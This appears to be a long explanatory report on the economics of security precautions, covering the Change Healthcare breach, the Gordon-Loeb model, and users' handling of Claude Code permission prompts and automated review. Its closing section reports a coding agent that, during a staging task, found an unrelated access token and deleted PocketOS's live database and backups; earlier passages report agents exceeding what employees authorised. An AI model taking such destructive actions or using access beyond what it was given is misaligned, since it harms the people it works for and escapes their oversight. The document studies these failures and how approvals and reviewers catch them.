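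Building rules provide protection that owners do not have to renew. New houses in high-risk areas must have foundations above the level that floodwater has a 1% chance of reaching in any year. Wagner estimates that this requirement reduces insurance payouts by 31%. Raising a house costs about $5,000 during construction and $15,000 to $150,000 afterwards, when very few owners do it.

### Longer contracts and longer horizons

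Gallagher suggests selling insurance for several years at a time or renewing it automatically. Someone who bought a five-year policy just after a flood would stay covered while their concern faded. The idea fits the evidence, but the rise and fall in purchases does not show how many people would sign a longer contract. Such a contract could also lock in a bad purchase by someone who overreacted to a flood on the news.

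Another approach is to state the risk over a longer period. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Accident probabilities and seat belt usage*, argue that drivers neglect seat belts because they think about one trip at a time, and the risk on each trip is too low to worry them. If the chance of a serious injury were 1 in 100,000 per trip, for example, it would reach 33% over 40,000 trips. Drivers might take the risk more seriously if it were stated that way.

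GAO likewise notes that a flood with a 1% chance each year has a 26% chance of happening at least once during a 30-year mortgage. If people ignore risks below a threshold, giving them the 30-year figure could bring the risk above that threshold without exaggerating it.

However, the premiums have to be added up over the same period as the risk. A $689 annual premium comes to about $20,700 over 30 years, and comparing the 26% risk with a single year's premium would make the insurance look like a better deal than it is. In the sandbox example, the fair comparison over ten years is between an 11% chance of losing $500,000 and 80 hours of the developer's time.

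## The Change Healthcare breach and the economics of company security

In February 2024, criminals broke into Change Healthcare, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group, through a login page that lacked a basic safeguard. Companies ought to handle choices about such safeguards better than households do, because a large company can hire security specialists, estimate its expected losses and learn from attacks on competitors. UnitedHealth, the largest healthcare company in the United States, had all these advantages.

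### A portal without a second login check

Change Healthcare carries claims and payments between doctors, pharmacies and insurers. It processes 15 billion transactions a year and touches one in three American patient records, according to the American Hospital Association's *Change Healthcare Cyberattack Having Significant Disruptions on Patient Care, Hospitals’ Finances* (2024).

The missing safeguard was multi-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity besides the password, such as a code from the user's phone. It usually stops an intruder who has only a stolen password.

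Andrew Witty, UnitedHealth's chief executive at the time, described the attack to the Senate (Witty, 2024, *Testimony of Andrew Witty*). On 12 February, criminals used compromised login details to enter a portal for remote access to Change's computers. They moved through the network and copied data, and nine days after getting in they released ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. UnitedHealth cut off Change's data centres, which kept the ransomware from spreading but also stopped claims and payments across the country. Witty decided to pay the ransom, which was $22 million according to Southwick (2024).

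UnitedHealth Group knew about the danger. It told senators in its *Responses to Questions for the Record for Andrew Witty* that its policies already required multi-factor authentication on systems that outsiders could reach. It spent about $300 million a year on security and employed over 1,300 people to work on it, and its board received regular reports on ransomware. Roll Call's *Change Healthcare lacked safeguards even as it gave security advice* (2024) points out that Change's own experts had published articles in 2022 urging healthcare companies to improve their security, including with multi-factor authentication.

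Backups did not prevent the outage either. Senators asked why Change had not separated its backup systems from the rest of its network. The company replied that critical services had duplicate servers in separate data centres, but that it was still upgrading both sets of servers when the ransomware struck. It had usable backups from before the attack, but to be sure the restored systems were clean, it had to spend weeks building a new environment for them.

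### Who paid for the breach

The breach cost UnitedHealth $3.09 billion in 2024, according to its annual results (UnitedHealth Group, 2025). Of this, $2.22 billion went on responding to the attack, including help for hospitals and doctors, and $867 million came from disrupted business. UnitedHealth Group's *Form 10-K* for 2025 records another $799 million set aside, mainly because the company expected some healthcare providers not to repay the loans it had given them after the attack. That would bring the total to about $3.9 billion.

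A company of UnitedHealth's size could bear even that cost, which in 2024 came to 0.8% of revenue. Net profit fell by $8 billion that year, but far more of the fall came from selling businesses in South America than from the breach. Healthcare Dive reports that profit reached a record $25.7 billion, excluding the attack and other items the company considers unusual. The share price hardly moved on the day Witty testified, according to Bloomberg Government's *UnitedHealth Hack Put Data of One in Three Americans at Risk*.

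Many other people and organisations also bore losses. The breach affected about 192.7 million people, more than half the US population, according to PYMNTS's *US Health Dept Says UnitedHealth Hack Impacted 192.7 Million Consumers’ Data*. The stolen files could include diagnosis codes, payment details and social security numbers. UnitedHealth offered two years of free credit monitoring. In 2024, the breach cost UnitedHealth a total of $16 per person affected, and much of that went to new systems and support for providers.

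Hospitals went without much of their income for weeks, although much of that money was delayed rather than lost. The American Hospital Association surveyed nearly 1,000 hospitals in March 2024, and 94% reported financial harm. Among the 82% with cash-flow problems, nearly 60% put the effect at $1 million a day or more. Of all the hospitals surveyed, 74% reported direct effects on patient care, such as delays in getting insurers to authorise treatment. These figures may overstate the harm, because the association lobbies for hospitals and badly affected hospitals may have been more likely to answer.

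Late payment alone can do serious harm to a small business. UnitedHealth confirmed that 90% of the country's 70,000 pharmacies had to change how they processed claims, according to NCPA (2024), an association of independent pharmacies. NCPA's *Statement for the Record* (2024) describes a regional chain that was down more than $4 million and closed two of its shops. Witty testified that 99% of affected pharmacies could process claims again by 7 March. But nine weeks after the attack, NCPA complained that independent pharmacies were still struggling every day, partly because some payments had not arrived.

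UnitedHealth took on part of this burden by lending providers $9 billion without interest in 2024, half of which they had repaid by the end of the year. But the loans did not replace customers who went elsewhere or help patients whose treatment was late.

### Whether the safeguard was worth buying

UnitedHealth's own losses were more than enough to justify the second login check, even without counting anyone else's. Suppose adding it to the portal would have cost $1 million a year, which is probably far too high. With $3.09 billion at stake, the check would have paid for itself if it lowered the yearly chance of such a breach by 1 in 3,090.

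UnitedHealth's policy already required multifactor authentication, but the portal did not comply. At the hearing, Witty said that the company was still trying to find out why, according to MPR News' *Change Healthcare cyberattack was due to a lack of multifactor authentication* (2024). The later written answers described the machine as an old Change server. UnitedHealth had bought Change in late 2022 and was still bringing the server up to its own standards more than a year later.

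This suggests that the safeguard took more work than it seemed to. A login check takes seconds, but someone has to find every old server in an acquired company and change it without breaking the services that depend on it. That explains a delay, but not why UnitedHealth left the portal open to the internet in the meantime. The employees responsible may have thought an attack unlikely or had more urgent work, but the reason isn't clear from the testimony or the written answers.

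The company may also have delayed the upgrade because some of the losses from a breach would fall on others. It would have had more reason to hurry if it had expected to pay for every closed pharmacy and delayed treatment. But this is hard to test with one breach, especially one that became famous because it went so badly, since companies that left a similar gap without suffering a breach get less public attention.

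After the attack, UnitedHealth sped up the upgrade of Change's systems and made the security firm Mandiant a permanent adviser to the board committee that oversees security. It also backed mandatory minimum security standards for the industry, including multi-factor authentication for remote access. HHS's *Change Healthcare Cybersecurity Incident Frequently Asked Questions* confirms that the health department opened investigations into UnitedHealth and Change. A court has let Nebraska's lawsuit go ahead, according to HIPAA Journal.

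A company that requires a sandbox for every AI agent could easily end up in the same position. To avoid that, it would have to check which agents run in one, including those that other teams set up before the rule existed.

### How much a company should spend

The standard model of this decision comes from the economists Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb, in *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002). It uses these quantities:

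- λ is the loss from a successful attack, and t is the probability that someone attempts one. Their product, L = tλ, is the potential loss.
- v is the probability that an attempt succeeds if the company spends nothing more on security.
- z is the extra spending on security.
- S(z, v) is the probability that an attempt succeeds after that spending.

Without extra spending, the expected loss is vL. The company chooses z to maximise its net benefit:

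net benefit = [v − S(z, v)] × L − z

It should keep spending until the last dollar avoids exactly one dollar of expected loss.

Suppose a successful attack would cost $2 million, the chance of an attempt is 50%, and the chance that an attempt succeeds is 40%. The potential loss L is then $1 million, and the expected loss is $400,000. Suppose also that every $50,000 spent on security halves the chance that an attempt succeeds.

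| Spending | Chance an attempt succeeds | Expected loss that remains | Spending plus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 40% | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| $50,000 | 20% | $200,000 | $250,000 |
| $100,000 | 10% | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| $150,000 | 5% | $50,000 | $200,000 |
| $200,000 | 2.5% | $25,000 | $225,000 |

The best amount lies between $100,000 and $150,000, at about $124,000. That is 31% of the original expected loss.

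The percentage depends on how well the spending works. If halving the risk costs only $10,000, the company should spend about $48,000, because by then little risk is left to remove. If halving the risk costs $300,000, it should spend nothing. The best share is highest, at 37% of the expected loss, when halving the risk costs about $102,000.

The 37% is 1/e, where e is about 2.718. If spending z multiplies the risk by e^(−kz), the best amount to spend is ln(kvL)/k. As a share of the expected loss vL, this is ln(x)/x, with x = kvL, which is at most 1/e. Gordon and Loeb proved the same limit for two families of functions, S = v/(αz + 1)^β and S = v^(αz + 1), where α and β describe how well the spending works. The exponential example belongs to the second family.

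Gordon and Loeb left open whether the limit holds more generally, and it doesn't. Jan Willemson (2006), in *On the Gordon & Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, constructed a case that met their general assumptions but in which the best level of spending was 50% of the expected loss. Under slightly looser assumptions, that level could come close to 100%. Yuliy Baryshnikov (2012), in *IT Security Investment and Gordon-Loeb's 1/e Rule*, showed that the limit holds if each additional dollar removes no larger a share of the remaining risk than the dollar before it.

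Safeguards that work only once they are complete don't meet that condition. Suppose a safeguard costs $240,000, does nothing until the company has paid for all of it, and then prevents 90% of the $400,000 expected loss. The safeguard and the remaining $40,000 of expected loss total $280,000, which is less than $400,000, so the company should buy it even though it costs 60% of the expected loss. A sandbox may be like this, since an agent that can still reach the production database through one forgotten password is not much safer than before.

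Even where the limit holds, it is a maximum, not a recommended budget. The model also assumes that the company makes one decision, cares only about the average outcome and faces attackers who do not react to its defences. Gordon and Loeb exclude catastrophic losses, for which an average would be a poor guide.

The function S describes what a budget achieves when the company spends it well, and that assumption matters more for the Change breach. UnitedHealth had a budget of about $300 million and still left out a safeguard that would have cost a tiny fraction of it. A larger budget would not necessarily have put that safeguard on the server.

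The model also counts only the company's own losses. In *Externalities and the Magnitude of Cyber Security Underinvestment by Private Sector Firms* (2015), Gordon, Loeb and colleagues added the losses of others. If outsiders in the example lose $3 for every $1 the company loses, the total expected loss is $1.6 million. Spending about $224,000 would be best for everyone together, but the company would still spend $124,000.

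### Typical and extreme breaches

A company needs an estimate of λ to use the model, and can look to past breaches for one. In *Examining the costs and causes of cyber incidents*, Sasha Romanosky (2016) studied a database of about 12,000 incidents. A typical incident cost the company less than $200,000, or 0.4% of its yearly revenue. This was about as much as the company spent on security in a year, and much less than businesses commonly lose to fraud, theft and unpaid debts. Romanosky concluded that many companies had little financial reason to spend more on security.

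These figures cover the years before large ransomware attacks became common. Even then, a few data breaches cost hundreds of millions of dollars, which raised the mean to almost $6 million among breaches with a known cost, compared with a median of about $170,000.

More recently, the International Monetary Fund's *Global Financial Stability Report* (April 2024) also found that most reported losses were small, but it estimated that extreme losses had more than quadrupled since 2017, to $2.5 billion. The Change Healthcare breach cost UnitedHealth more than that in 2024 alone.

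Romanosky's figures cover only the breached company's own costs, so they leave out most of what pharmacies and patients lost in a case like Change's.

### When one company's safety depends on another's

A hospital with excellent security still lost its income when Change went down. Attacks on hospitals can also affect neighbouring hospitals. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* (2023) found that emergency departments near a hospital group hit by ransomware became busier and their patients waited longer, although the attackers had not touched those departments' systems.

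In *Interdependent Security* (2003), Howard Kunreuther, who led the flood insurance surveys of the 1970s, and Geoffrey Heal studied how such links affect the decision to buy protection. One of their main examples was an airline that screens its own passengers' bags but can still lose a plane to a bomb in a bag transferred from a careless competitor.

In the simplest case, two firms each decide whether to pay for protection. A firm without protection has a 10% chance of suffering a direct loss of 1,000. It also has a 20% chance of infecting the other firm, which would lose 1,000 as well. Protection prevents the direct loss and stops the firm from infecting the other, but an unprotected firm can still infect a protected one. Each firm can lose the 1,000 only once.

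If protection costs 90, a firm's expected cost depends on what both firms do:

| | The other firm protects itself | The other firm does not |
|---|---|---|
| **This firm protects itself** | 90 | 90 + 200 = 290 |
| **This firm does not** | 100 | 100 + 180 = 280 |

The 180 is the 20% risk of infection multiplied by the 90% chance that the firm has not already suffered a direct loss.

If the other firm protects itself, protection saves this firm an expected loss of 100 and is worth buying at 90. If the other firm does not, protection saves only 80 and is not worth buying, because there is a 20% chance that the infection would cause the loss anyway. Both firms may therefore protect themselves, at an expected cost of 90 each, or neither may, at an expected cost of 280 each. In both cases, neither firm would gain by changing its decision alone.

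A small change could move both firms to the better outcome. If a customer or regulator makes one firm buy protection, protection becomes worth 100 to the other firm, which will then buy it too. A subsidy of slightly more than 10 would also work, since protection would then cost less than 80. Promises to buy protection might even be enough if each firm trusted the other.

If protection cost 150, neither firm would buy it whatever the other did, although both would be better off if each paid 150 than if each faced an expected loss of 280. Each firm ignores the expected loss of 200 that it could impose on the other. Promises would therefore not be enough, and only a binding rule, a large enough subsidy or liability for infections would change the decision.

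The problem also grows with the number of firms. If ten other firms were unprotected and each had an independent 20% chance of infecting this one, protection would save it only about 11. This may be one reason a company like UnitedHealth would support mandatory standards, though it also had an obvious interest in appearing cooperative after the breach.

The game only partly fits the Change breach. Change did not need to worry that a careless pharmacy would make Change's own login check pointless. The pharmacies depended on Change much more than it depended on any one of them, so the simpler problem of losses falling on outsiders probably mattered more.

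### Companies with too little to lose

Making a company pay for the harm it causes should correct this, if the company can pay. Steven Shavell explained in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that a company cannot lose more than it owns, so it has no financial reason to prevent the part of a loss that exceeds its assets.

Suppose the $500,000 loss in the opening sandbox example would fall on customers, who would sue, and the firm has only $50,000. The firm's own expected loss is then $2.50 a day instead of $25. The sandbox would prevent 80% of the firm's expected loss, saving it $2 a day, but costs $3.33 a day. The firm therefore skips the sandbox, even though it would prevent $20 of expected harm a day.

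A higher penalty would make no difference, because the firm could not pay it. Any firm with less than about $83,000 to lose would make the same choice. Future profits are part of what a firm has to lose, so owners who expect their business to do well have more reason to be careful than its bank balance suggests. The same limit applies to liability rules for AI agents when a small firm runs an agent on other people's data.

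UnitedHealth was far from that limit. Its shareholders' equity was about $98 billion at the end of 2024, enough to pay for the breach many times over. Its incentive to prevent a breach was too weak only to the extent that the people harmed could not make it pay, for example because a patient could not show what the theft of a medical record had cost.

### When users are right to ignore security advice

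Companies often leave the daily effort of security to their employees and customers. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009) that users who reject security advice are often right, because the people who give it treat users' time as if it had no value.

One of Herley's examples is the advice to read web addresses carefully to avoid phishing, in which a fake website tricks people into giving away their passwords. Herley estimated direct losses from phishing in the United States at about $60 million a year and valued the time of 180 million internet users at $14.50 an hour. If each user spent one minute a day checking addresses, that time would be worth about $15.9 billion a year, over 260 times the losses. Checking would not be worth that much time even if it prevented every loss. Banks also usually refunded the stolen money,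 which gave users even less reason to check.

Herley's calculation is persuasive for the individuals he had in mind, but it applies less well at work, where one employee's password can expose millions of other people. Suppose 100,000 employees each spend a minute a day on a second login check, and their time is worth $50 an hour. Over 240 working days, the check costs $20 million. If a breach would cost $3.09 billion, the check is worth it once it lowers the yearly chance of a breach by about 0.65 percentage points. An employee who skips it to save a minute may be making a sensible personal choice that is very bad for the company.

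Losses can also be low partly because people already take precautions. Phishing might pay much better if everyone stopped looking at web addresses. Herley's estimate therefore limits only what more caution could save, since losses could rise above it if people became less careful.

There is also experimental evidence that rejecting a safeguard is sometimes reasonable and sometimes a mistake, even when people know the odds. For *Dancing Pigs or Externalities?* (2018), Elissa Redmiles, Michelle Mazurek and John Dickerson built a simulated bank account with real money at stake. They told participants the risk that someone would break into the account and how much a second login check would reduce it. They measured how long the check took and valued that time at each participant's estimated wage. Slightly more than half of participants made the choice that was best for them financially, and people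 did better when the risk was higher.

Herley's argument is strongest against safeguards that need constant attention and rarely catch anything, and much weaker against a sandbox that runs in the background once someone has set it up. Permission prompts are closer to checking web addresses, since people have to spend a few seconds on them hundreds of times and nearly always answer yes.

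## Developers who approve or switch off Claude Code's permission prompts

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and 25% of interactive sessions start in a bypass mode, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic released these figures to support making automated review the default in its own product. It had an interest in showing that prompts work badly, so other evidence matters too.

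### What a prompt shows

When a user chooses to review actions by hand, Claude Code stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. Anthropic's documentation gives the example of an agent that wants to run a project's tests. The prompt shows a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command itself ("npm test") and a question asking whether to proceed. The user has four possible answers:

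- yes
- yes, and don't ask again for commands like this one
- yes, and switch to automated review
- no, with an optional comment telling the agent why

Two of the four answers reduce the number of future prompts. "Don't ask again" saves a rule in a settings file, and for commands the rule applies to every later session on the same project. A single answer that approves several chained commands can save up to five rules.

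Most of these rules contain an asterisk, which stands for any text. The rule "git log *" lets the agent look through a project's history in Git, the program most developers use to store versions of their code. The rule "git *" lets it run every Git command, including some that discard unsaved work. A rule for an interpreter, a program that runs scripts, is broader still, because a script can do almost anything the user can.

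One click can create a broad permission rule. In *Claude Code (Part 4)*, the blogger haddley describes choosing "don't ask again" the first time the agent used PowerShell, a Microsoft program for running commands. Claude Code then saved a rule that allowed any PowerShell command. According to the current documentation, the prompt offers this option only when it can show everything the rule would allow, but if the rule contains an asterisk, the user still has to work out which commands it covers.

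### How often people approve

Users approve 97% of the commands Claude Code asks to run, but only 61% of its plans for whole tasks. Anthropic takes this gap as a sign that many people approve commands by reflex.

The gap is weaker evidence than it looks. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, someone who read every prompt and refused only the dangerous commands would approve 99.9% of them. Careful and careless users would therefore both have high approval rates. Rejecting a plan is also a normal part of the work. According to Anthropic's *permission modes*, users reject a plan by choosing "No, keep planning", which lets them tell the agent what to change, so someone who liked most of a plan might still choose it.

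In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule by hand that let the agent run some shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer, without asking. Anthropic adds that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% had rules allowing interpreters, which are programs that run code, and that these rules amount to the same thing. It is unclear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those with a rule. In the first case, nearly everyone with a rule had a very broad one; in the second, about half did, or about 24% of all active users. The company also reports that the share was growing by about one percentage point a week.

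The 25% of sessions that started in bypass mode are harder to interpret because some of them may have been isolated. Anthropic's documentation says to use this mode only in an isolated environment where the agent cannot cause damage, and the figure does not separate sessions that followed this advice from those with no protection.

People also give the agent more freedom as they gain experience. New users let it act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with roughly 750 sessions did so in more than 40%, according to an earlier Anthropic study described in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic's explanation is that they stop checking every step and intervene when something goes wrong.

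Part of the rise may reflect people adjusting the product to their liking, since it initially asked about every action. Anthropic makes this point in the text reproduced in The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026). People who had a bad experience may also have stopped using the product long before their 750th session.

Interrupting the agent is a poor substitute for approving its commands, because a deletion command can finish before anyone has read it. Developers also interrupt mostly for other reasons. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. 65% said they intervened when the agent misunderstood the task or went in the wrong direction, and 34% when it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

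### One dangerous command among many harmless ones

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to find out whether people notice a dangerous command. The testers did coding work in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the research company recorded the tester's answer. Approving it did no harm, because only the text of the prompt had changed.

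The testers blocked 13.6% of the dangerous commands. Automated review blocked 89% of the same commands. The published totals give the overlap between the two:

| | Automated review blocked it | Automated review allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester blocked it** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that automated review missed. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

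Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The decline fits approval fatigue, the tendency to approve prompts without reading them after seeing many harmless ones. But the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest, which could explain some of the decline.

Fatigue within the session cannot be the whole explanation, though, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on. They may have brought the habit of approving from their ordinary work, or may never have thought of reading the prompts as part of the job.

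The sample is too large for chance to explain the difference between 13.6% and 89%. It is less certain that developers would behave the same way at work. The testers were not using their own code and had nothing to lose, which probably made them less careful, though knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. Developers working on a project they cared about would probably catch more than 13.6%, but the experiment doesn't show how many more.

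People in Yan's experiment did much better, blocking 60% of the actions that went beyond the assigned task, although they too had nothing at stake. Their prompts described each action in plain language, such as permanently deleting an old work timesheet. They had nothing to do except supervise, and 7 of the 18 actions went beyond the task. Anthropic's testers were busy with something else and saw one dangerous command in a whole session. Any of these differences could account for the gap.

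An earlier Anthropic test also suggests that attentive users help catch unauthorised actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, describes 52 real cases in which an agent went further than an employee had authorised. Automated review missed 17% of them. Some cases were included because an employee had refused the action. Anthropic wrote that switching to automated review was arguably a step backwards for people who approve every action carefully.

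In the blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that constant approval requests do not produce safe behaviour, but points out that automated review would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands. A developer who stops reading prompts because a model reviews them still needs to limit what the agent can reach.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026. It started with sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, from users who had agreed to let the company analyse their data. A model then scored the severity of any harm in each session from 0 to 10, where 7 meant something like deleting rows from a company's live database. It also judged how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

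Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a harmful action of severity 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with automated review. The gap persisted at every severity level Anthropic tested.

However, users chose between manual approval and automated review themselves, and may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work. Anthropic recommends reviewing high-stakes changes to live systems by hand. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, uses automated review for all his coding but returns to manual approval when the agent's work affects other teams. If many users do this, manual sessions would contain more serious harm even if people reviewed as well as the model.

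The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions, so a comparison of overall rates depends on how often each kind of session was flagged. As an invented example, suppose the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of those with automated review. Flagged sessions with serious harm would then make up 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all sessions with automated review, and manual approval would look slightly safer.

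Broad permission rules could also explain some of the difference. In a session with manual approval, a saved rule that allows an interpreter lets the agent run scripts without showing them to the user. Automated review ignores such rules and checks the scripts. Some of the harm in "manual" sessions may therefore have come from commands that nobody saw because the user had allowed them weeks earlier.

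The comparison shows that manual approval failed to prevent serious harm in some real sessions. It is much weaker evidence that automated review would have prevented that harm, and the experiment provides better evidence on that question.

### Settings files that developers published

The security company UpGuard (2026) independently collected 18,470 Claude Code settings files from GitHub, a website where developers share code, and counted what each file allowed the agent to do without asking.

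| Command | What it can do | Share of files that allow it |
|---|---|---|
| find | Search for files, and delete them or run commands on them | 29.0% |
| rm | Delete files and folders permanently | 22.2% |
| curl | Download from the web or send data to it | 21.3% |
| git push | Send changes to a shared copy of the project | 19.7% |
| python | Run any Python script | 14.5% |
| node | Run any JavaScript program | 14.4% |
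| bash | Run any shell command | 2.6% |

Only 1.1% of the files contained a rule that forbade anything. The share of developers who had such rules is probably higher, because they can also put them in other settings files that apply to all their projects or to a whole company.

The sample is unusual because developers normally keep these files, which hold their personal settings, out of the code they publish. Those who published them may be less experienced than most users, or may have been working on hobby projects with little to lose. Newer versions of Claude Code have also reduced one of the risks by asking before they run a "find" command that deletes files or runs other programs, even if the user has saved a rule for "find".

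UpGuard's figures still support Anthropic's on the main point, that many users have given an agent standing permission to run almost anything, but they don't show why. A user who let an agent delete files may have considered the decision carefully or may have clicked once without much thought.

### What developers say they do

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 developers and then ran a survey. Of the 107 people who answered the questions on permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

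About 77% of the surveyed developers also said they checked more carefully when an agent asked to write or delete files or gain extra privileges, and 64% said they did so when a request was unexpected. These answers are hard to reconcile with the experiment, in which 86% of testers approved a clearly dangerous command. People may overestimate how carefully they read, or the surveyed developers may be more careful than paid testers. Some respondents came from the researchers' own contacts and online groups about AI agents, so the survey may have attracted people with strong views about permissions.

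In the interviews, developers described how their attention faded. One was worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after many similar requests. Another complained that the point was to work faster, and stopping every ten seconds to click something defeated it. A third said they almost stopped reviewing when a job was due in three hours.

In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of developers often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected services. This difference suggests that developers give some weight to risk. It is reasonable to approve a familiar, harmless action without much thought.

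Developers who carefully reviewed an agent's code were not clearly more careful about approving its actions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers. The difference was small enough to be due to chance.

### Ignorance of the danger

Wu and colleagues found that 70% of developers who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. This is evidence against the idea that developers skip the prompts because they don't know what could go wrong.

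The difference remained after the researchers accounted for how often and how long people had used agents. This adjustment matters because heavy users might both hear about more incidents and approve more actions. The survey was done at a single point in time, so it cannot show that hearing about incidents makes people careless. But it is evidence against the idea that more stories about destroyed files would solve the problem.

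Developers can still misjudge the risk of a command they are asked to approve. In the laboratory experiments, people who overestimated how often a rare loss occurred kept gambling because most rounds ended well. A developer who worries about agents in general may likewise approve the next command because the last 200 were harmless.

Shifting the loss to someone else does not explain the behaviour well either. If developers were careless because their employer would pay for a loss, they should be more careful with their own projects, but 31% of those surveyed by Salerno and colleagues said they were more careful at work. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, however, the 65 developers working on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm were less careful than others with six of seven types of action. Neither survey asked who would pay for a loss.

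### The time it takes to read every prompt

The time it takes to read prompts is a better explanation, and by the expected-loss test it can be a good reason not to read them. In the opening sandbox example, reading 200 prompts a day would cost $44, more than the entire $25 expected daily loss without a sandbox, so it would not be worthwhile even for a developer who caught every dangerous command. A developer who prevented only 13.6% of that loss would save $3.40 a day, enough to justify reading about 15 prompts.

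If ten times as much were at risk, a developer who prevented 60% of the expected loss would save $150 a day, and reading the prompts would be well worth the time. But it is hard to keep up that level of attention for hundreds of prompts.

Refusing to read 200 permission prompts a day can be sensible, but usually only if another safeguard replaces them. Using bypass mode, which skips the prompts, may be a good choice inside a sandbox, but on an ordinary work computer it leaves most of the risk in place.

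Fewer prompts do not necessarily make people more careful. In another part of Yan's experiment, 35 people first decided, for each of four kinds of action such as spending money or deleting something, whether the agent should go ahead, ask first or never do it. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then received an average of 11 prompts instead of 18. Yet when the agent asked about actions beyond the assigned task, they approved 67% of them, compared with 40% among people who were asked about every action.

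The 35 people saw prompts only for the kinds of action they had chosen to be asked about, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of seeing fewer prompts. Setting the rules may have already made them feel protected. A reduction from 18 prompts to 11 is also much smaller than one from hundreds to a few, so the result provides little evidence about what would happen if a coding agent asked only once or twice a day.

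### Trust in the agent

Developers may also read prompts less carefully because agents have been reliable. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 57% said they were more likely to grant a request when they trusted the tool or its maker from experience or reputation. If a newer model makes fewer mistakes, a developer is less likely to catch one by reading a prompt, so reading it is less useful.

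But even 750 sessions without a disaster would only show that the risk is probably below about 1 in 250 per session. At that rate, someone who runs several sessions a day could still have a disaster every few months. The same record is much better evidence that the agent usually understands the task and writes useful code, and people can easily let their trust in that ability extend to its ability to avoid disasters.

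Whether developers are right to trust an agent depends on how often it proposes a seriously harmful command in ordinary work. The approval rates do not measure this, because people refuse commands for many reasons and approve some harmful ones.

### Prompts that are hard to judge

Some prompts give even an attentive reader too little information to judge the request. Zhong and colleagues found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of their 290 reports of agents misusing files. Automatic approval contributed to 80 of these and uninformative prompts to 31, with some overlap. The reports cover only cases that went wrong, so they do not show how often prompts are unclear in normal use.

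*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) compares the prompt designs in use. Agents give the most information when they present a plan or show the exact proposed changes to a file. The most common prompts show only a command on a single line. Users reject plans much more often than commands, and another reason may be that a plan gives them something to disagree with.

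A developer approving a command may read only the agent's description of it, such as "Run the test suite." According to Anthropic, the model that reviews Claude Code's actions doesn't see these descriptions, because the company does not want the agent to be able to persuade the reviewer to make a bad decision. The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's earlier actions, so it can check whether the user asked for a deletion or whether a script the agent wrote earlier contains something dangerous.

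The command in the experiment with 1,053 testers was clearly dangerous as written, so poor information does not explain the results. Poor information matters more when a command looks harmless, such as one that runs a script. Rewriting the permission prompts for such commands would help, but only if people read them.

Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected the exact changes to their code were less likely to approve destructive commands and access to sensitive files without close review. This is weak evidence that showing an action's effects would help, because these developers may simply be more careful people. Wu and colleagues suggest that prompts should preview which files a command would change, but they leave future studies to test whether this leads to better decisions or only more confident ones.

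## PocketOS and other data destroyed by coding agents

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental businesses. The command was clearly a deletion, but it identified its target only by a string of letters and numbers. Even a careful person reading the command in a permission prompt would have had to look up the string to learn that it referred to the live database.

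PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, wrote *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* the day after the loss, when he thought the last three months of data might be gone for good. Mahmoud Abdelwahab wrote *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* for Railway, which hosted the database, after the company had recovered the data. The two accounts agree on the order of events but not on the credential that made the deletion possible.

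### From a test task to a deleted database

Crane was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the service for testing, when it ran into a login problem. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, Railway's name for a storage disk.

To do so, it needed access to Railway. It looked for a token, an access key for programs, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. It then sent a deletion request to Railway's API, the interface through which programs give Railway instructions. The API deleted the volume at once, without requiring confirmation. According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds.

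Deleting the volume erased PocketOS's live data and its backups. The newest copy Crane could recover was three months old. On Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

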